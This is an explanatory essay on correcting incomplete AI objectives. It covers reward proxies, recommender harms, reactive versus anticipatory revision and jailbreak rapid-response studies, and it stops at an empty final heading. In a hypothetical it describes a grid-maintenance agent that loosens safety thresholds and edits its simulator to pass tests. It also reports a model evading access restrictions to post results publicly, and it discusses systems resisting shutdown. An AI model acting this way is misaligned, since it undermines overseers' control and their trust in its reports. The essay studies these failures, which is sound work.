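# Correcting Incomplete AI Objectives Before or After Harm

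## What an incomplete objective is and when it can be corrected

An AI system's objective is whatever people train or instruct it to achieve. Developers may express it as written rules or as a reward signal, a number that scores the system's behaviour during training. Either way, the objective usually has omissions, which are things people care about that the objective does not mention or its reward signal does not register. People can add what is missing after they have seen the damage, or try to find it before the system goes into use. Much of the disagreement about incomplete objectives is about which of these to rely on.

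More careful drafting would not eliminate omissions from an objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a language model's objective as an incomplete contract, the economists' term for an agreement that cannot cover every circumstance. Law, custom and economic incentives fill the gaps in contracts between people, and the paper argues that AI systems need comparable support because nobody can specify desired behaviour completely. An incomplete objective can cause harm even when the system deceives no one. According to *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

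One example is a content recommender, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of what they see and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the recommender gains nothing by preserving diversity or well-being, and it can increase its reward by reducing them when that frees a slot in the feed for something more lucrative.

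Experiments on real platforms have found losses of roughly this kind. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a February 2023 study in which 806 Twitter users rated tweets from the platform's engagement-based ranking and from a chronological feed. Of the political tweets in the engagement-based ranking, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users also said they wanted to see the ranking's political tweets less than the chronological ones, although they rated its tweets overall slightly higher. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a longer trial on Bluesky, another social network. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential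 election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Both studies compare one ranking with another, so they do not show what happens as a single system optimizes harder. The clearest account of that is mathematical.

### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each number measures an attribute that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute. In addition, no attribute $i$ can fall below its floor $b_i$.

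The person cannot change the world directly and must act through a "robot", which stands for any AI system. The robot receives a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, with $J < L$. It then moves the world through feasible states, pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value. Nothing else about the robot's behaviour is fixed, so the results hold for any optimization method.

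Theorem 1 concerns where this ends. If the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, and if the state settles at some point $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

The robot ends up reducing every attribute the proxy leaves out to its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have finished optimizing.

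An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimization becomes as bad as one likes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *$u$-costly* if maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to $u$ or below. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum without settling there, the requirement is that utility keeps returning to $u$ or below.) The theorem links this to a property of the set

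$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u \,\}.$$

The set is compact for every $u$ if and only if, for every $u$, every proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute $k$, there is some level $B$ such that optimization is $u$-costly whenever $b_k < B$. Loosely, compactness here means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem therefore requires that extremes are bad and that an unmentioned attribute can fall a long way. Diminishing returns can make the set compact, for instance when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to cost, its marginal cost never falls below some positive amount, and the utility it yields per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

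### The recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the recommender as their example. Utility is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. They give no starting values, so suppose the feed begins with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose also that the robot raises revenue and engagement together and changes diversity and well-being only when it must.

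| Point on the path | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Utility peaks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility is back where it began | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The squares total 80 at the start, which leaves some slack, so rewarding revenue and engagement at first raises utility from 16 to about 19.5 without reducing diversity or well-being. Once the slack is gone, any further increase in revenue or engagement requires reducing diversity or well-being. The first of these trades still raise utility, to 20, but later ones lower it to about 14.1, below where it started.

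The proxy rises along the whole path, so anyone watching only the proxy sees steady success. Most of the damage comes near the end. Raising revenue and engagement from 5 to 6 lowers utility by about 0.5, raising them from 6 to 7 lowers it by about 3.5, and the last 0.07 lowers it by nearly 2 more. A correction in this example therefore prevents most of the damage if it comes slightly late, but not if it comes very late.

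### Changing the objective while the system runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person intervene every $\delta$ units of time. The person sees the whole history of the state, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Without some limit on the robot, this helps very little. In the worst case, the robot destroys much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once, for a gain of zero. The model therefore adds the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it wastes no resources. An efficient robot may reduce diversity, but only to get more revenue or engagement.

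The choice of proxy then depends on what the paper calls sensitivity, which for attribute $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

or how much utility the next unit of resources would buy if the robot spent it on that attribute. Theorem 3 tells the person to mention the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities and to value them as true utility does, treating the unmentioned ones as fixed at their present levels. The $J$ chosen must have strictly higher sensitivities than the rest, $U$ must be concave and $C$ convex (roughly, returns do not increase and costs do not get easier), and both must be smooth. There is then a neighbourhood around the current state in which any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility. The logic is that of a good trade, since resources leave attributes where they buy little utility and go to attributes where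 they buy more. The guarantee is local because sensitivities change as the state moves.

Proposition 4 turns this local guarantee into a rule about how often checks are needed. If the robot's speed stays below $\varepsilon$ and checks are $\delta$ apart in time, the robot travels at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between them. Each interval of optimization leaves the person better off as long as a ball of radius $\varepsilon\delta$ around the current state fits inside the neighbourhood of Theorem 3, so a faster robot needs more frequent checks. After each interval, the person can choose a new proxy and continue.

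In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' incomplete proxy is the one given by Theorem 3. It remains the right choice until all four attributes reach 5. At that point the sensitivities are equal, the guarantee no longer holds, and the person should stop the robot. An omission can therefore be harmless, even sensible, for a long time and become harmful later without any change in the objective. The Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, also notes that how often the person updates the proxy matters even when every change to the world is reversible.

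*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a rough empirical parallel. Its experiments used feedback to repair faulty reward functions, then trained new systems on the repaired versions. Training the new system for substantially more steps than the repair had used worsened performance in a simulated glucose-monitoring task but improved it in a simulated pandemic task. A repair that works under one amount of optimization may not work under more, and the paper advises retraining with the same number of steps as the repair.

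### Criticism of the model

The guarantee for interactive correction rests on generous assumptions. The person must see every attribute without lag, including the ones too hard to measure, and must know the sensitivities. A new proxy must take effect immediately, and the robot must do nothing to prevent the change. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these assumptions remove the problem that made proxies necessary. Designers leave well-being out of the objective because they cannot measure it, and a person who could measure every attribute and its effect on utility would have little need for a proxy. This objection seems right, and it is the main reason not to read Proposition 4 as a description of what companies can do today. Changing the proxy over time can still sometimes prevent the harm, a weaker lesson that Neth accepts.

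Neth's objections to Theorem 2 are more technical. The theorem shows that optimization would be ruinous if the floors were low enough, but they might not be. For example, if the recommender had started with diversity and well-being at 4 instead of 6, even unlimited optimization of the incomplete proxy would have raised utility from 12 to 14.1. The compactness condition also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although things can go wrong even when there is a worst possible outcome. In a simple two-attribute example, Neth compresses utility into a bounded range without changing how it ranks the states. The robot still ends up in the same bad state, but the condition no longer holds.

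Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in the best feasible states at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. If this holds, maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance is a little stricter than the argument needs. The recommender example fails the condition because, with diversity alone at zero, utility could still reach about 17.3, more than the starting 16. But by Theorem 1 the recommender is heading toward zero for both diversity and well-being, where utility can reach only 14.1. Both conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but like Theorem 2 they describe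 the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives.

The model is also limited to proxies that leave attributes out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. They consider the states where no attribute can rise without another falling, and prove that if any of these states has a utility of $\eta$ or less, some proxy that includes every attribute would drive the world to a utility of $\eta$ or less. In the recommender example, if the designers added diversity and well-being but weighted revenue and engagement seven times as heavily, the system would settle at (7, 7, 1, 1), with a utility of 16, no better than its starting point. Correcting an objective therefore requires deciding how much a missing attribute counts, as well as naming it. Cross and colleagues prove only that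 such proxies exist, and do not estimate how often training would produce them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one further remedy, in which the robot holds unmentioned attributes constant, and it raises difficulties of its own.

### Two kinds of revision, and the delay before a fix works

In the model, the person acts at fixed intervals with full knowledge. Outside the model, it matters why the objective is changed. *Reactive revision* means changing the objective after people have observed harm from an omission. *Anticipatory revision* means changing it because someone predicts such harm, before it occurs in use. A platform that adds a diversity term after users complain of a narrow feed is revising reactively. If it adds the term because a pre-launch trial suggested the feed would narrow, the revision is anticipatory.

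In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A failure like this is easier to correct after somebody has identified it, because a change to the reward can then typically rule it out, whereas there are too many possible failures to list in advance. But waiting for a failure to appear can be dangerous, since the first visible sign of loosened thresholds might be a catastrophic blackout. They suggest continually updating the objective as a candidate remedy, and leave open the conditions under which it would work.

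The amount of harm that reactive revision allows depends on the *correction delay*, the time from when the harm starts to when a working fix is in use. This delay has four stages.

The first is noticing the harm. Neth points out that people may not be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse when much of what they value is hard to measure, and that the effects of optimization may arrive late.

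The next step is to trace the cause. In the model, the robot causes every change, but a real community's well-being may decline because of an election or a hostile campaign. For years, studies of ranking algorithms were mostly observational and often inconsistent. Brady says the debate stalled partly because independent researchers could not control the algorithms they studied.

People must then choose a fix, which can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In the Twitter study, a simulated ranking based on what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by showing fewer tweets from the other political side. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent instead. The recommender had been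 showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. It learned from their responses to the clips and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. The platform had added a message about well-being without changing the recommender's engagement objective.

Finally, the developer has to put the fix into use. Legal or institutional commitments may hinder this, as may a system that resists being switched off. If the fix fails, the delay before correction continues. Luo and colleagues tracked users for two months, but a platform that had counted only how many people saw the reminders could have recorded the campaign as a success.

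Proposition 4 includes only one of these stages, the wait until the next check. In practice, the distance that must fit inside the safe neighbourhood is closer to the system's speed multiplied by the whole correction delay.

Anticipatory revision avoids the delay if it comes in time, but only for harms that somebody can see coming. A harm is *foreseen* if someone in a position to warn the developer predicted it before it occurred. It is *foreseeable* if the information and methods of the time would have allowed a prediction at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone made one. That gives four cases:

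- Someone foresaw the harm and the developer acted on the warning. Such cases are easy to undercount, because a harm that never happened leaves little trace.
- Someone foresaw the harm and the developer did not act. Better forecasting would not have helped here, since the failure lay in the decision.
- The harm was foreseeable but everyone missed it. The sleep reminders arguably belong here, because researchers already knew that recommenders learn from the behaviour they provoke, and a small trial with a long follow-up could have exposed the problem.
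- The harm was unforeseeable at the time, which leaves reactive revision or some protection that does not depend on naming the missing item.

Sorting real events into these cases requires attention to dates and evidence. Brady says engagement algorithms are doing "exactly what critics have long argued", but a criticism made after a platform adopted engagement ranking doesn't show that anyone foresaw that platform's first harms. It could still have warned a company that adopted the same ranking later. The same experiment found that the engagement feed led users to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The researchers had not anticipated an effect in that direction, so this harm was not obvious. Whether it was unforeseeable depends on what a cheap pilot study could have found beforehand. Designers may also predict some omissions and miss others, and whether this partial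 foresight is enough depends on how much harm the missed omissions do before anyone corrects them.

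## The case for correcting objectives after harm is seen

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the argument for waiting in the 1970s and 1980s, while Americans were arguing over nuclear power and industrial chemicals. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he described a conflict between two ways of coping with risk. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. *Resilience* is the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. Anticipatory revision of an AI objective is a kind of anticipation, while reactive revision is part of resilience, which also includes the money, knowledge and organization people need to recover.

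### Wildavsky's argument

The weakness of anticipation is that it relies on prediction. Wildavsky observed that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have, so a society that guards against everything it can imagine will mostly guard against things that never happen. Even a correct warning may not be enough. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky write in their article *Risk and Safety* that people also need to know how probable the harm is and whether an effective remedy exists. They call the knowledge and organization this takes "large, often impossibly so". The short-video platform that promoted sleep reminders had correctly identified late-night use as a problem, but its remedy made the problem worse.

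Precautions also use resources and forgo benefits. Wildavsky gives the fullest statement of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Short reviews in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He judges a policy by "net benefit", not "no harm". Blocking a new technology may prevent the harm it would have done, but also leaves in place any older harm the technology would have reduced. Doctors who order unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits spend money that could have bought more safety elsewhere. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risks about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. Even if that estimate greatly overstates the effect of income, money spent on one precaution is not available for another.

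People also learn things from errors that they could not have forecast. Wildavsky wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that people remove the faults as they gain experience. If fear of error leads people to run fewer trials, they have fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more faults uncorrected. His advice, which Short quotes, was to "sample the unknown in small doses" rather than take large gambles, so that people stay in practice at dealing with surprises. Heavy precaution can also make surprises worse. Small organizations are least able to afford it, so activity becomes concentrated in a few large ones, which are likely to respond to the unexpected late and all in the same way.

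A simple comparison makes the trade-off explicit. Let $c$ be the cost of preventing one possible harm, including any benefits forgone. Let $p$ be the chance that the harm would otherwise occur, $D$ the damage it would do before a fix worked, and $r$ the cost of the fix. If the precaution always works, it is worth taking on average when

$$c < p\,(D + r).$$

Suppose a developer can list 200 possible omissions and guard against each for 1 unit, at a total cost of 200. Five of them would cause harm, each doing 20 units of damage before correction and costing 2 units to fix. Waiting would then cost 110, so it is the better policy. If each harmful omission did 50 units of damage before correction, waiting would cost 260 and guarding against all 200 would be cheaper. Wildavsky thought that people underestimate the cost of guarding against an omission and rarely know how likely it is to cause harm.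 His argument also requires the damage before correction to be modest, and that damage grows the longer correction is delayed.

### When he thought anticipation was better

According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If they have just one of these kinds of knowledge, he still favoured more resilience and less anticipation, because prevention might do more harm than good.

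In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But the possible nightmares are potentially limitless, and a society could use up its resources preparing for them. Ten years later, Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he held that resilience is usually better.

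Wildavsky recommended a mixture of the two policies. He conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, so they should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they appear. For the developer with 200 possible omissions, if the 40 that look most worrying include four of the five harmful ones, guarding against those 40 and waiting for the fifth comes to a total of 62 units, less than under either policy alone. The saving depends on how well the developer can pick the 40.

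Short accepts that some initial risks are necessary for long-term safety but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Adding up benefits and harms ignores who receives them, and people harmed by others' errors have little reason to be consoled by a gain to society. Wildavsky also assumes that companies' short-term interests are compatible with learning from error, which research has often contradicted. Many of the hazards that societies have learned to control were discovered only because governments had paid for extensive public health monitoring. This last objection seems the most serious for AI objectives, because a recommender's owner has an immediate reason to measure revenue and much less reason to pay for measurements that would reveal a decline in users' well-being.

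### What use reveals that tests miss

OpenAI calls its version of the argument *iterative deployment*. The company releases increasingly capable systems and tries to learn from each how to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published around March 2025, says that if AI were going to become world-changing in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

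The statement gives two safety reasons for releasing systems step by step. The first is that developers learn about risks from real use, which reveals faults that tests miss. The second is that society gets time to adapt, which affects whether it can absorb the harm while developers are learning. A developer could be right that release will reveal faults but wrong about how much harm society can absorb in the meantime.

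There is good evidence that tests before deployment can miss unwanted behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, researchers had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark it was working on contained conflicting instructions. The model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the results to a public code repository.

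OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to do better. It added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July 2026 had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. Only the additional training is meant to change what the model does of its own accord, so only the training comes close to reactive revision in the strict sense. The monitor limits the damage when that training fails.

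Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool, made by the health software company Epic, that passed validation and then failed in use. In this case and in OpenAI's, developers who had run tests, and had every reason to want them to work, still learned something important from use. Neither case shows that the failure was unforeseeable. OpenAI says that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss what a model does over long ones, and somebody could have drawn that conclusion before staff began using the model.

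Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the doctrine's burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own history and said the new statement subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The statement is more mixed than that, since OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize, and that it may restrict some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings. But Brundage is worried about cases where the evidence is unclear, and requiring proof of danger when nobody knows $p$ in effect sets $p$ to zero.

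### Whether society can absorb the harm meanwhile

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put resilience at the centre of their approach to AI risk. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces their new research organization, describes alignment as one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change, which would leave more time to notice problems and respond.

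Narayanan and Kapoor argue more fully in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that methods which assess or forbid a technology in advance work poorly for AI, because its risks are hard to determine before deployment. They also distrust calculations like the one above, because there is no useful class of past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer policies that would help no matter which forecast turns out to be right. These include early warning systems, mandatory reports of adverse events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and support for institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press.

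Governments have to set up most of these measures before the harm occurs, so resilience in this sense involves preparing people to limit damage whose exact form they have not predicted. In the comparison above, that means reducing $D$ without knowing which omission will cause it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes a similar view. It describes adaptation as a repeating three-step cycle and holds that society builds resilience by getting better at carrying out that cycle.

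Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that early errors should be small, because a system has to handle less critical decisions reliably before an organization lets it make consequential ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important. This is plausible for a system that takes commands too literally in every setting, but less reassuring about omissions like those in the first section's recommender, where the objective was harmless, even sensible, until optimization had gone far enough.

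The argument also depends on organizations being as careful as the essay expects. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key thing to monitor. By December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the second claim is weaker than it was in 2025. The first claim is unaffected, because using AI in a power grid would still reveal faults that tests had missed, but people would discover those faults while the grid was relying on the AI.

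### How much a few failures can teach

Trial and error is more attractive if one observed failure lets developers prevent many similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a language model to give harmful answers its training should have made it refuse. At the time, attackers were publicly breaking even the best defences within hours of release. The researchers asked how quickly a developer could recover.

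The researchers tested six families of jailbreak on three language models, each protected by a filter that checked incoming requests. They gave the defence a few successful examples from each family and compared five ways of using them. All five used another language model to generate similar examples, up to 1,000 per family. The researchers then measured how often new jailbreaks succeeded, both from the same families and from altered versions that the defence had not seen. They also measured how often the system refused harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

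The best method retrained the filter on the observed and generated examples together. With one observed example from each family, it cut the success rate by 99.6 percent for jailbreaks of the same kind and by 93.6 percent for the altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers retrained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, 12 percent of new attempts still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used the full set of generated examples. In this setting, developers could use a single failure to defend against a whole family of failures, provided they generated more examples from it.

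The altered versions were still based on jailbreaks that the defence had seen. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) ran a harder test, training a model on two or three of five kinds of jailbreak and testing it on the rest. Some protection carried over, and how much depended on which kinds were used in training. Human defenders also show partial repair. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a 2023–24 online game and found that 78 percent of breaches led to a changed defence when the victim returned within a week. The success rate of similar attacks on players who had changed their defence then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. *GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) still described existing defences as struggling against new kinds of jailbreak, though this was its motivation for proposing another method, not an experimental result.

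These results support limited optimism, because fixes work well beyond the exact failure observed but become less reliable as new failures become less similar to it. The results also concern defending a model against deliberate misuse, and the best method in *Rapid Response* changed a filter rather than the model's objective. Omissions from an objective are often harder to extrapolate from. Designers who know that a recommender has reduced the diversity of users' feeds cannot infer from this that its objective also omits well-being.

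### Whether the premises hold

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States had regulated five technological risks, including nuclear power and toxic chemicals. They considered trial and error a necessary part of complex decisions, but unpromising for some environmental risks, where a single trial can expose billions of people, the results may be irreversible and evidence may take decades to appear. They were surprised to find that the record was fairly good. They acknowledged that this might be luck, or that some of the damage had yet to emerge, but they also found that regulators had limited possible damage in advance, made cautious assumptions and tested actively instead of waiting for experience. The good record is therefore weak evidence for trial and error alone.

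AI developers partly control how much harm an error can do. OpenAI's long-running model was in limited use by the company's own staff when it misbehaved, so OpenAI could pause it before many people depended on it. Similarly, a flawed recommender can harm far fewer people if it is tested on 2,000 users than if it is switched on for everyone at once. Limiting the trial does not help when a single failure can do serious damage. Peng and colleagues say that relying solely on rapid response may be inadequate in such cases.

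The encouraging evidence also comes from settings where failures are unusually easy to see and trace. *Rapid Response* assumed that developers could recognize a successful jailbreak after it happened. The game studied by Chen and colleagues showed each player the full text of every attack and whether it had worked, and OpenAI could inspect its model's sessions. Nobody has a comparable record of a community's well-being. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that harm from a vehicle failure is relatively easy to attribute to the product and immediately damages the manufacturer's reputation, while harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute and the research remains contested. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the premise that harm can be seen and traced will hold for only some omissions,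 and harm that stays hidden will not prompt any correction.

A developer can often reverse a change to software, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. But reversing a change does not necessarily reverse its effects. When the long-running model posted its results publicly, OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries later cited it. No one was hurt, and the spread of a better training method may even have been welcome. If the post had contained dangerous information, the result would have been much worse, and closing the post would have done no more to stop the information spreading.

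The slowest stage of the correction delay determines whether a fix arrives before the harm spreads. Developers can shorten some stages by preparing for them. Peng and colleagues recommend monitoring, rewards for outsiders who report faults, and procedures for testing and releasing updates quickly. These measures help most when the harm is easy to recognize and the developer controls the remedy. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence of harm took some twenty-five years to accumulate for the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. If an AI system's effects on a community take as long to establish, the correction will come decades late even if the developer can retrain the model overnight.

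## The case for finding omissions before harm is done

A correction that comes decades late still helps the people alive to benefit from it, but after some harms nobody could correct anything. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and even world wars by trial and error, because such disasters recurred and humanity survived each one. An existential disaster would happen only once, so Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks. He says that people must anticipate new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before any harm occurs.

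One of his examples is an omission from an AI objective. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the inequality $c < p\,(D + r)$, the damage $D$ is then so large that a precaution can be worth a high cost $c$ even when the probability $p$ is small.

Wildavsky's complaint that the imaginable nightmares are endless still applies. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which turned out to be physically impossible. Bostrom still counts this as an existential risk, because people can act only on what they know at the time. Anyone who follows that rule will sometimes work to prevent things that could never have happened. The effort seems worthwhile when missing a real danger would be irreversible,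 but it is harder to justify when the harm is a narrow feed on a social network.

An error can also be irreversible without being catastrophic. In November 1982, engineers sent new software to Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars, to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) uses the story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to argue that a channel for corrections gives no protection against errors that damage the channel. An AI developer would face the same problem if a change to a system's objective made the system resist later changes.

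### Collingridge's dilemma

Sometimes correction remains possible but becomes too expensive. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but people know too little about the effects to justify it. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", because other technologies depend on this one and would have to change too. In 1908 the car's design was easy to change, but in Collingridge's view nobody could have anticipated air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.

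Acting is cheapest before the harm occurs, which seems to favor anticipation, but Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix cheaply. Croy objects that this advice also depends on prediction. Making decisions easier to correct costs money, and how much to spend depends on how often mistakes will occur and how serious they will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have known how much monitoring it would cost.

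Croy thinks that predictions become reliable gradually. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. This view seems a better guide to AI objectives than Collingridge's blanket pessimism. A company launching a recommender today can study what earlier recommenders did, whereas a company giving an AI agent control of an electricity grid has much less precedent to study.

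### Harm that arrives late or stays hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) asks what else could stop people from learning by trial and error. He describes most engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He expects humanity to survive if this loop works for AI, so he thinks research should concentrate on the situations where it breaks down. Two of these, a sudden jump in capabilities and a system that behaves well to deceive its developers, were already familiar, and most of the essay is about simpler ones.

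Leaded petrol is his example of delay. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people took a long time to appear. No laboratory test would have revealed that harm, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, which is in effect what happened.

A policy of waiting for harm fails when there is a delay like this, but foresight is still possible. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so when companies began adding it to petrol in the 1920s, somebody could have asked where the lead would go. In 1908, before anyone had thought of adding lead to petrol, people were unlikely to ask that question.

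Harm can also stay hidden because people have rewarded a drop in its visible signs. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers respond by making the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but the software works no better for customers, and over time it gets worse because more of its faults go unnoticed.

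Wentworth thinks that *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely, has the same effect. It removes some faults that the raters notice, but it also favours behaviour whose faults they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive and no great ability. Reactive revision can therefore lengthen its own correction delay, because the failures left after each round are the ones people are worst at seeing. Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That verdict is stronger than his argument, because he accepts that the method also fixes real problems and does not measure how the two effects compare.

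Foresight only partly helps here. The executive could have predicted the developers' response, which Wentworth considers obvious. But a company that looks for faults before release, then trains the model until its tests no longer show any, creates the same incentive as the dashboard. Wentworth regards this as one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail. The company can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training, provided it doesn't keep revising the model until the model passes those too.

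### Questions nobody asks and warnings nobody can check

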